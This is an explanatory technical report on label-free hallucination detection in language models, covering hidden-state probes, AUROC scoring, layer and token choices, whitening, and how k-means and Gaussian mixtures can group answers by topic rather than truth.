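# Detecting hallucinations in language models without labels, by clustering hidden states into pseudo-labels

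## The problem and the four steps of the method

Large language models write fluent text, and some of it is false. Hallucination detection is the task of identifying the false text automatically. One approach trains a small classifier to predict whether an answer is likely to be true from the model's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes the answer. Normally the classifier learns from examples that people have marked as true or false. Several research teams have tried to drop this requirement. They collect answers that nobody has checked, sort them into groups by their hidden states, and train the classifier using the groups as provisional labels.

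### What counts as a hallucination

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. This definition covers two different faults. Naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia is factually wrong, since the capital is Riyadh. If a model's summary of an article includes a detail the article doesn't contain, the summary is unfaithful to its source, even if the detail is true.

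One fault can occur without the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is factually correct but contradicts the supplied passage.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference between the faithfulness and factual rules. It breaks an answer into claims and compares each with a reference text R. Under the faithfulness rule, the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support even one claim. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts R, or is a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. Both rules accept a bare correct answer and reject a wrong answer or a correct one with a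 false detail. They disagree about a correct answer with a true extra detail. If the reference is just "Jane Austen" and the model correctly adds the year she finished the manuscript, the answer is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but not under the factual rule.

In this report, a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. An answer to a trivia question with no document attached is a hallucination if it is false, while an answer about a supplied passage is a hallucination if the passage doesn't support it.

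In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower definition of hallucination that covers only confident errors, so "I don't know" never counts as one. Only 35% of the papers they audited define it that way. The distinction matters in practice because they also found that existing detectors flag admissions of uncertainty more often than confident errors.

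### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the price "$1,699" becomes four tokens: the dollar sign, the 1, the comma and the 699. This example comes from *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a collection of model answers with a label on every claim.

The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every token and mixes in information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the top layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats.

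OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B, two openly available models often used in this literature, each have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A twenty-token answer therefore produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that some of these numbers would carry information about truth because that information helps the model predict text. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is fairly likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well should have some internal trace of which sentence was true.

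The same model can still write falsehoods, partly because it commits to one token at a time. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. Once a model has written that the town lies "in the republic of", it can no longer finish the sentence correctly, because Morocco is not a republic. It then writes "Niger".

### The supervised starting point

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind computes

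p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. That number serves as the estimated probability that the answer is hallucinated (or truthful, depending on how the labels run).

Azaria and Mitchell's method, SAPLMA, is a slightly more complex probe. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they wrote true statements from the rows of a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. They fed each statement to a model, recorded the hidden state of its last token at a chosen layer, and trained a network on these states to output the probability that the statement was true.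 The network had three small inner layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

The probe was always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning what a plausible atomic number looks like. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the labels were shuffled at random, accuracy on the training data dropped from 86% to 62.5%, which suggests that the probe had been relying on real structure in the hidden states and was too small to memorise arbitrary labels. Results like these may not carry over to new kinds of data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random performance for probes outside their training distribution.

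### Why labels are scarce

Azaria and Mitchell could label thousands of statements with little effort because the statements came from tables. There is no such table for checking the answers a model generates. When Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7B, three people had to check every sentence on the web.

Labeling claims by hand is slow. Dentan and colleagues found that people label roughly 350 claims an hour, so their dataset would have taken about 100 hours. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) puts the cost of human labels at around $3,000 for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a standard collection of answers with their unsupported passages marked.

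A probe for one model is also useless on the hidden states of its successor, because hidden states from different models are not interchangeable. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, note that changing the model invalidates the probe, and that nobody outside the company can probe a model behind a closed interface. Their probes got worse even when they accidentally loaded the same model at a different numerical precision. New models also make new mistakes, so labelled answers gradually stop resembling what the current model writes. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), which introduced one of the label-free methods, cites this need for continual relabelling as a main reason to work with unlabelled answers.

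The argument is weaker than it was in 2024, though, because strong language models now do much of the labelling. Dentan and colleagues paid about $50 to have two OpenAI models label their whole dataset, and *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) uses a model as judge so that the detector can keep up with model updates without manual effort.

Labels are also easier to reuse across models than probes, because a label belongs to a piece of text and any open model can process that text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on one model using answers from another, and it did almost as well as a probe trained on the model's own answers. Rathmayr and colleagues run one fixed "observer" model on the answers of all the other models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026)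 also finds that detectors work on other models' answers, though they generally work best on their own model's.

The automated judges still need a reference to check answers against. Dentan and colleagues supplied a Wikipedia page known to contain each answer. Obeso and colleagues gave their judge web search, but its labels still matched a human's on only 84% of a sample of 50. The case for doing without labels seems strongest where no such reference exists, or where sending every answer to a stronger model is not an option.

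### The unlabelled data as a mixture

Unlabelled answers are plentiful, since any model in use produces them all day. Du and colleagues describe such a collection as a mixture of two distributions:

P = (1 − π)P_true + πP_hal.

Each answer can be modeled as a random draw from one of two distributions. With probability π it comes from P_hal, the distribution of hallucinated answers, and otherwise from P_true, the distribution of truthful ones. The answers are unlabeled, so the task is to infer which distribution each one came from.

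Nobody knows π in advance, and it varies a lot. When Valjakka and colleagues had people check the answers of three mid-sized models, the hallucination rate was 30% on TriviaQA and 72% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. So even the assumption that most answers are true can be wrong.

The formula is also symmetric, since swapping P_true with P_hal and replacing π with 1 − π leaves P unchanged. One therefore cannot tell from the mixture alone which component is the truthful one, however many answers one collects. Identifying it requires an extra assumption or a few checked answers.

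### The four steps

The label-free methods differ in detail, but the clustering procedure has this outline:

1. Extract one vector of hidden-state numbers for each answer.
2. Split the vectors into groups, usually two.
3. Decide which group is the hallucinated one, and give every answer a pseudo-label accordingly.
4. Train a classifier on the vectors and their pseudo-labels.

A pseudo-label is a provisional label that comes from a procedure rather than from a person or a reference answer. Step 4 uses pseudo-labels in place of the true labels used in SAPLMA. For instance, *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) trains a network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, as in SAPLMA, on noisy pseudo-labels.

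Suppose a model has answered 1,000 different questions. It answered "What is the capital of Saudi Arabia?" with "Jeddah". The numbers below are invented.

In step 1, the researcher runs the question and its answer through the model together and saves the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer. The real vector would have 4,096 entries, but this example uses a vector with two, (3, 1).

Step 2 groups all 1,000 vectors. Suppose it finds one group of 640 answers centred on (0, 0) and another of 360 centred on (4, 2), and assigns each answer to the nearer centre. The Jeddah vector is √10 ≈ 3.2 from the first centre and √2 ≈ 1.4 from the second, so it joins the group of 360.

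The groups have no labels yet. In step 3, the researcher might assume that most answers are truthful and label the smaller group "hallucinated". This gives the Jeddah answer the correct pseudo-label, although nobody has looked up the capital.

Step 4 trains a probe to separate the 360 vectors from the 640. If the model later outputs that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the probe takes the hidden state of that answer as input and might return 0.9.

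Errors in one step carry into the next. If the Jeddah vector had landed nearer to (0, 0), the probe would have trained on it as an example of a truthful answer, and nothing in its training data would have corrected the mistake. An error in step 3 is worse because it reverses every label. In Valjakka and colleagues' HotpotQA sample, 72% of the answers were hallucinations, so the rule "the smaller group is the hallucinated one" would mislabel every answer even if step 2 worked perfectly.

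### A different use of clustering: semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, a better-known detector that also needs no labels, is easy to confuse with the method above because it also uses clustering. It clusters answers by meaning, and uses neither hidden states nor a trained classifier. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question ten times and put two answers in the same cluster when each implies the other. In the simplest version, they then compute the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each cluster. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and a five–five split between two meanings gives about 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is making the answer up, as when it names different targets for the cancer drug sotorasib on different tries. Hidden-state clustering instead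 takes a single answer to each of many questions, and works only if the resulting groups correspond to true and false answers. Once its classifier is trained, it needs no repeated sampling. It might also catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training data, which semantic entropy is not designed to find.

### Scoring a detector

The usual score for all these detectors is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Take five answers:

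| Answer | In fact | Detector's suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.9 |
| B | truthful | 0.6 |
| C | hallucinated | 0.4 |
| D | truthful | 0.3 |
| E | truthful | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two hallucinated answers with each of the three truthful ones makes six pairs. A ranks above B, D and E, while C ranks above D and E but below B. The detector therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. If step 3 had swapped the two groups' labels and the scores had been reversed, the AUROC would have been 1/6, or about 0.17.

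AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the cut-off between "flag" and "pass" doesn't affect it. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector flags A and B, misses C, and classifies three of the five answers correctly. SAPLMA's accuracy was also lower than its AUROC on sentences that OPT-6.7B generated. At the best layer, accuracy was 64% and AUROC was 0.76, because the probe rated too many sentences as true but still ranked them fairly well.

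Computing an AUROC requires true labels, even for a detector trained without them. Researchers often produce these labels by measuring how closely an answer resembles a short reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues found that such automated labels agree with a human checker much less than two human checkers agree with each other. Similarity scoring can mislabel a correct answer as a hallucination when the answer adds a true detail, which lowers the AUROC of a detector that correctly accepts it.

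## Turning an answer into a vector

A clustering algorithm works on one vector per answer, so the researcher has to pick one of the answer's many hidden states or combine several. The researcher also decides what text the model reads and whether to rescale the resulting vector. These choices determine which answers are close together, and so which groups the algorithm can find.

Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from comparisons that used true labels, and most of it from supervised probes, so it is only a rough guide to what suits clustering. Clustering mostly follows the directions along which answers vary a lot, so it can miss one along which they barely vary, even if a probe could use it.

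### What the model reads

The simplest input is the answer alone. This works for a full sentence such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", but a short answer such as "Jeddah" is neither true nor false without its question. Du and colleagues therefore put the question before the answer. When the answer should be based on a passage, the input also includes the passage, as it does for Rathmayr and colleagues' observer model.

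The useful hidden states are those at the answer's tokens. Hidden states at the question's tokens depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same whatever answer follows. When Rathmayr and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token before the response, their probes scored about 0.52, close to guessing.

One can also ask the model to check the answer, then use the hidden state from that check, as *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* does.

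### Last token or average

The usual choice is the last token's hidden state, because it can contain information from the whole answer. The main alternative is the average of the hidden states over all T tokens of the answer, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T.

The measurements conflict. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging did better than using the second-last token at all 28 combinations of layer and model they tried, by 0.10 to 0.12 AUROC when each method used its own best layer. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the last token did better than averaging on all four models, by 0.04 to 0.24.

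The likely reasons are answer length and which tokens were averaged. The responses in Rathmayr and colleagues' data can be as long as a paragraph, and the unsupported detail can appear anywhere in it. The H-Node paper averaged over a sequence containing a question followed by its answer. If that average included the question's tokens, much of it could not depend on the answer.

The last token is also a poor choice when the model doesn't stop. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which corner of Missouri the radio station WMBH is in. It answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated itself until it hit the 30-token limit, so the last hidden state came from the middle of a repeated sentence. They suggest taking the last token of the first sentence instead.

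They also measured how well this separates true from false answers, which matters more for clustering than a probe's score does. The silhouette score of one answer is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to answers with the same true label and b its average distance to answers with the other label. An average near 1 means two tight, distant groups, and one near 0 means that they overlap. Stopping at the first sentence raised the average from 0.006 to 0.101 on TriviaQA and from 0.012 to 0.261 on PsiLoQA, another question-answering set. On HotpotQA it stayed at zero. Even the improved values are mostly low, so a clustering algorithm should not expect to find two clearly separate clouds.

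The hidden state should come from the same position in every answer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that hidden states at different positions have different averages and spreads. The paper fitted a direction at the last token, then applied it to every token and kept the highest score. This did worse in every case than using the last token alone. A clustering that mixed positions could sort answers by position.

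### Which layer

Du and colleagues compared the layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Detection improved up to roughly layers 8 to 14 of 32 and then declined. They think this happens because the early layers are still gathering context, while the final ones are geared to predicting the next token and become overconfident.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained a probe at every layer of three models with roughly 7 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the best layer was 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. On two dialogue datasets, Llama's best layer was 12 or 13 and Mistral's was 14, while Qwen's stayed at 18. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the probe at the best layer scored 0.952, compared with 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last.

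Two other papers favour later layers. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which covers questions about financial documents, AUROC rises until about two-thirds of the way up the model and then stays level. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) combines four layers between 60% and 85% of the depth.

| Work | Models | Reading | Best single layer, as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | last token | 25–44% |
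| Lee and colleagues | three of about 7B | last token | 38–64% |
| *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* | four small models | last token | about 50% |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | four of 3B–14B | average | 50–58% |
| *Confidently Wrong* | three of 8B–9B | average | 50–67% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | average | 80–85% |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so its layer 18 is proportionally much higher than layer 14 of Llama's 32. Three of the teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, and they nearly agree. Lee and colleagues found layers 12 to 14 best, *Confidently Wrong* reports layer 16, and Rathmayr and colleagues chose the middle layer, which was the lowest they tried.

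Scores also differ little between layers near the best one. On TruthfulQA, layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B all scored above 0.93, and the best score was 0.943, so which of the neighbouring layers scores highest may be partly luck.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's preference for upper layers is harder to explain. On HaluBench, a question-answering collection from several domains, their single-layer scores rose from 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.898 at 85%, though most of the gain came by 70%, where the score was 0.882. They tested no higher layers, so we can't tell whether the signal fades near the top. Their model has 80 layers and is much larger than the others, which might matter. Averaging over tokens doesn't seem to explain the preference, because Rathmayr and colleagues also averaged and still lost 0.05 to 0.08 by moving to the final layer.

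Where the answers come from may also matter. Lee and colleagues used pairs of right and wrong answers prepared in advance. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction that separated those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself, which is no better than guessing. So the best layer for prepared answers may not be the best for generated answers, which label-free methods usually use.

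### Which place inside the layer

Each layer of a language model, also called a block, has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. The block adds the results to the vector it received and passes the sum on. One can save that sum, usually called the "hidden state", or the output of either part before it is added.

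Du and colleagues compared all three on TruthfulQA and on TydiQA-GP, a reading-comprehension set:

| Vector taken from | LLaMA-2-7B-chat, TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2-7B-chat, TydiQA-GP | OPT-6.7B, TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7B, TydiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| block output | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.690 | 0.757 |
| attention output | 0.756 | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.735 |
| feed-forward output | 0.761 | 0.933 | 0.732 | 0.810 |

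The block output was best for LLaMA and the feed-forward output for OPT, and the main results use the better one for each model. The choice hardly matters for LLaMA, where the gaps are 0.03 or less and dividing the TruthfulQA questions differently moved the method's score by 0.02. The OPT gaps of 0.04 and 0.05 look more substantial, but finding them required labels.

### Centring, scaling, whitening and dropping dimensions

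Many clustering algorithms compare two vectors x and y by their squared distance, the sum of (xⱼ − yⱼ)² over all coordinates j. Coordinates with a large spread contribute most. If a few of them vary widely with the topic of the question, the algorithm will tend to group answers by topic.

**Centring** subtracts the average vector from every vector. This changes the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but leaves the distances between them unchanged. Centring matters for methods that compare directions, because raw hidden states can all point almost the same way. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, measured cosine similarities of about 0.993 between hidden states of the small model GPT-2 and their nearest cluster centre, where 1 means the same direction.

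**Scaling** divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no single coordinate dominates. It doesn't correct for correlated coordinates, so if a hundred of them vary with the topic, the topic still counts a hundred times.

**Whitening** deals with this overlap as well. It first expresses each vector in terms of the principal components, the directions of greatest variation, which are uncorrelated. It then divides each component by its standard deviation. In an invented example, topic varies along a component with standard deviation 10, and truth along one with standard deviation 1. Whitening shrinks a difference of 10 in topic to 1 and leaves a difference of 2 in truth at 2, so the difference in truth is now the larger one.

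But whitening also amplifies every component that holds only noise. In 4,096 whitened dimensions, the squared distance between two random answers averages about 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. If the averages of the true and false answers are 1.5 apart along one direction, that gap contributes only 2.25 to the squared distance between a true answer and a false one. Also, with 512 answers, at most 511 components have any variance, and whitening the rest would mean dividing by zero.

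Lee and colleagues found that whitening lowered their supervised probe's score from 0.952 to 0.790, which they attribute to amplified noise. Whitening could well hurt a clustering algorithm more, because the algorithm lacks the labels that the probe used to learn which directions to ignore.

Korun argues for whitening, but the evidence that it helps find hallucinations is weak. In GPT-2-small, 16 of the 768 principal components hold 98% of the variance. Korun kept 256 components, whitened them and ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with 40 clusters. In all 20 runs, texts that began with an ambiguous phrase such as "The bank announced record levels of" lay closer to a cluster centre than texts on made-up subjects. However, the difference was statistically significant in only eight runs, and the experiment compared kinds of prompt rather than true and false answers. Whitening also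 erased most of the information in the vectors' lengths.

**Dropping dimensions** keeps only the first k principal components. This removes the low-variance components' contribution to distances, which includes a lot of noise. Rathmayr and colleagues raised their probes' scores from 0.79–0.85 to 0.88–0.89 by keeping 512 components. But keeping all dimensions and penalizing large weights more strongly worked slightly better, so the gain came from preventing the probes' weights from overfitting rather than from removing useless dimensions, and clustering has no such weights.

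Clustering risks losing the truth signal because the components are ranked by variance, not relevance. In Lee and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, a probe restricted to the top five components scored 0.795, while one using five directions chosen with the help of labels scored 0.926. With 100 components the probe scored 0.925, against 0.940 with all of them. Reducing to 100 dimensions therefore seems fairly safe, unlike reducing to a handful.

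Reducing the number of dimensions can't fix a badly assembled dataset, however. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) describes an attempt to cluster hidden states with k-means after reducing them to 100 components. The dataset mixed vectors from different layers, with five per hallucinated response and 32 per truthful one. When plotted, the vectors formed a horn shape that followed the change from layer to layer, and the clusters showed no obvious pattern.

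### Choosing a layer without labels

The comparisons above all need labels, and in practice the label-free methods often use some at this step. Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of components and the cut-off between the groups on 100 separate validation pairs. On TruthfulQA, that is about a fifth of the 512 answers left as unlabelled data. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements their method, goes further and uses the labels of its training data to set the number of components, the direction of the score and the cut-off. By default it also averages over tokens at the final layer, whereas Du and colleagues used the last token and mostly found middle layers better. Scores published under the same method name can therefore come from quite different vectors.

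The simplest option without labels is to fix the layer in advance. This reduces the performance of supervised probes only slightly. Lee and colleagues lost 0.011 on average by using the middle layer, and *Confidently Wrong* reports no loss on two models and a loss of 0.013 on the third from fixing the layer at two-thirds depth.

Poor layers may hurt clustering more than supervised probing, because clustering has no labels to correct for them. Lee and colleagues still got 0.944 when they averaged supervised probes from all layers, including the poor ones. When Du and colleagues summed their unsupervised scores over all layers, AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.786 to 0.658. The two studies used different methods and data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

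The other option is an indirect criterion. Wang and colleagues use intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. For each answer, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In data that fill d dimensions, the median ratio is 2^(1/d), or about 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.04 for twenty, so they can estimate d from the observed ratios. They estimate d at every layer and choose the layer where it first peaks, skipping any peak that is followed by a higher value within the next few layers. They hypothesise that the first peak reflects meaning, while a later and often higher one reflects the choice of words.

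Averaged over five question-answering sets, probes at the chosen layer scored 0.725 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.853 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes at the layer with the highest dimension scored 0.684 and 0.807. Choosing the first peak worked about as well as training a probe at every layer and comparing validation losses, which requires labels. But the final test was again a supervised probe, so it is still unknown whether the first peak is also where true and false answers form separate groups.

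Such criteria call for some caution. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) chose its layers by a different published criterion and later tried random layers on one small model. The random layers did as well or better, though the paper tested only one random set. Until someone tests these criteria on clustering, a layer between half and two-thirds of the way up seems a sensible default for models of around 7 billion parameters.

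## Splitting the vectors into groups

Step 2 takes one vector per answer and divides the answers into groups. The simplest methods are k-means, a Gaussian mixture and a threshold on the top principal component. Each returns the division that best fits its own criterion, without using any information about truth.

### K-means

K-means with two clusters tries to find two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, that make the total squared distance

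J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is the vector of answer i, and c(i) is the cluster (1 or 2) that it belongs to. The algorithm starts from two arbitrary centres and repeats two steps:

1. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of its vectors.

Neither step can increase J, so the assignments eventually stop changing. The result may not have the lowest possible J, so users normally run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result.

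The boundary between the two clusters is always flat. A vector x belongs to the second cluster when it is closer to μ₂ than to μ₁, which simplifies to

2(μ₂ − μ₁)·x > ‖μ₂‖² − ‖μ₁‖².

In the earlier example, the centres were (0, 0) and (4, 2), so a vector joins the group centred at (4, 2) if twice its first coordinate plus its second exceeds 5. The Jeddah answer at (3, 1) gives 7, so it joins that group. Like a simple probe, this rule compares a weighted sum with a cut-off.

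Splitting the vectors into two clusters reduces their average squared distance to the nearest centre by p(1 − p)‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², where p is the share of answers in one cluster and μ₁ and μ₂ are the cluster centres. K-means maximises this reduction, so it favours centres that are far apart and clusters of similar size. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for two equal clusters, but 0.09 if the hallucinated answers form one cluster and make up only a tenth of the total. K-means also weights all directions equally, so it works best when the groups are round and equally spread out. It returns two clusters even if the data form a single cloud.

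### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes each group with a bell-shaped distribution instead of just a centre. It models the density of the vectors as

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares, μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages, and the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how each group spreads in different directions. This is the mixture of truthful and hallucinated answers from the first section, with a specific shape for each part.

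Each answer gets a soft membership between 0 and 1. Its membership in the second group is

r₂(x) = w₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) / p(x).

The usual fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation, also alternates between two steps. It computes each answer's memberships from the current shares, averages and covariances, then updates all three using the memberships as weights.

Suppose the two groups in the Jeddah example have shares of 0.64 and 0.36 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The Jeddah answer then has a membership of 0.97 in the second group. An answer at (2.5, 0.5) is on the same side of the k-means boundary, but its membership is only 0.60. The classifier in step 4 could give such borderline answers less weight.

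A mixture model can handle groups of unequal size and elongated shape, but it has many more parameters. In 4,096 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred answers. Researchers can reduce the number of dimensions first or ignore correlations between coordinates, as *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) does.

The bell shape is also an assumption. Lee and colleagues found that true and false answers vary by nearly the same amounts along their main directions, so the two groups differ mostly in their averages. But neither group followed a normal distribution in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and some were almost as flat as a uniform distribution. A two-part mixture might use both parts to fit one large, flat group.

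### The top principal component

The third option centres the data, finds the direction v₁ along which the vectors vary most, and gives each answer the score

v₁·(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average vector. Answers with positive scores form one group and those with negative scores the other.

This works if truth is the largest source of variation in the data. It also helps if the groups are similar in size, because the threshold is the overall average. Suppose truthful answers centre on +1 and hallucinated ones on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If 90% of the answers are truthful, the average is 0.8, so about 42% of the truthful answers fall below the threshold and are misclassified.

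The largest source of variation can easily be which prompts the researcher happened to choose. Korun first compared three kinds of prompt with 15 examples of each, and one measure separated them in 90% of runs. With 30 examples of each, the same measure separated them in 5% of runs. The false result came from the 16 principal components that hold nearly all of the variance.

### Is anyone using the plain procedure?

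No published hallucination detector seems to run plain k-means or a Gaussian mixture on hidden states and then train a classifier on the groups. This method is best seen as the basic scheme that published systems modify.

Du and colleagues' method is the closest to clustering hidden states into pseudo-labels, but it sorts answers by how far their hidden states lie from the average along the main directions of variation. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) models truthful and hallucinated answers as two clusters, using a small labelled set. Other systems create pseudo-labels without clustering. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* derives them from the model's uncertainty. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (2024) has the model continue Wikipedia articles and checks whether the continuation starts with the name that comes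 next in the article.

Lee and colleagues list a method called "KM-Unsup", which scored 0.765 on TruthfulQA. The name suggests unsupervised k-means, but they never define it, so the score is hard to interpret.

The plain scheme does exist for images. *ESMC* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hidden states of a model that takes both pictures and text as input. It runs k-means, keeps the 10–40% of vectors nearest to each centre, and trains a small network with the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. The prompt and the token whose hidden state is used determine whether the same photographs of cars are grouped by colour or by manufacturer. The groupings scored 0.81 for colour and 0.88 for manufacturer, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the true categories and 1 means a perfect match.

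A set of hidden states can contain several valid groupings, and the user has to guide the algorithm to the right one. This is harder for hallucinations because the obvious groupings of a set of answers are mostly unrelated to whether the answers are true.

### When topic outweighs truth

When researchers cluster hidden states from language tasks, the groups often correspond to the type of task. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* ran k-means with five clusters and got groups that roughly matched factual retrieval, computation, reasoning, questions with false premises, and narrative. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered solutions to maths problems and found that they group by the model's approach.

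Clustering can group answers by topic instead of by truth. For example, suppose a collection covers two equally common topics, and half of the answers on each topic are true. Each vector has two coordinates. The first is +6 for one topic and −6 for the other, and the second is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each coordinate.

Along the topic axis, topic contributes 36 to the variance and noise contributes 1. Along the truth axis, truth and noise contribute 1 each. Truth therefore accounts for 1/39 of the total variance, or about 2.6%.

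Splitting the answers by topic reduces the average squared distance to the centre from 39 to about 3, while splitting them at zero on the truth axis reduces it only to about 37.6. K-means therefore splits by topic, and so do the other two methods. Half the answers in each cluster are true and half are false, so cluster agreement, the share of answers whose pseudo-label matches the true label, is 50%.

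Rescaling the axes to equal variance doesn't fix this. The average squared distance is then 2, and splitting by topic reduces it to 1.03, while splitting by truth reduces it only to 1.32. The clustering still splits by topic because the topic values form two tight clumps, whereas the values for true and false answers overlap so much that they look like a single hump.

Subtracting each topic's average vector from the answers on that topic makes all three methods split by truth, because the variance along the topic axis drops to 1 while the variance along the truth axis stays at 2. Cluster agreement rises to about 84%. Noise pushes the other 16% of answers over the boundary.

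If nobody has recorded the topics, one could cluster the answers to find them, subtract each cluster's average, and cluster again. This would work in the example, but real datasets have more topics, and the topics are less distinct. The first clustering might also pick up part of the truth signal, which the subtraction would then remove.

Topics also differ in difficulty. Suppose 70% of the answers are true on one topic and 30% on the other. Splitting by topic now gives a cluster agreement of 70%, even though it doesn't separate true answers from false ones within a topic. Subtracting the topic averages raises agreement only to about 78%, because those averages contain some of the difference between true and false answers.

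The example is also optimistic because it has only two coordinates. Suppose a researcher has 512 answers, each with 4,096 coordinates, and every coordinate contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. Chance alone would then produce a direction with an apparent variance of about 15, compared with 2 for the truth axis. With 100 coordinates, chance would produce a variance of about 2.1. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the problem is probably less severe in practice, but it is a reason to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering.

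### The measured geometry of truth

Lee and colleagues found similar proportions in real models. For each of their nine combinations of model and dataset, they computed the truth direction, the line joining the average hidden state of true answers to that of false ones. This direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance.

The truth direction carried most of the usable signal. Ranking answers by their position along it alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while a probe that used every dimension scored 0.928, or 0.952 with a penalty on large weights. When Lee and colleagues removed the truth direction from the data, detection AUROC fell to 0.499, which is chance level.

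That last result is less informative than it sounds, because it would happen with any labels on any data. Removing the direction between two groups' averages makes the averages equal, and the best linear probe for two groups with equal averages has all its weights at zero. The stronger evidence is that a single direction with so little variance separates the answers so well.

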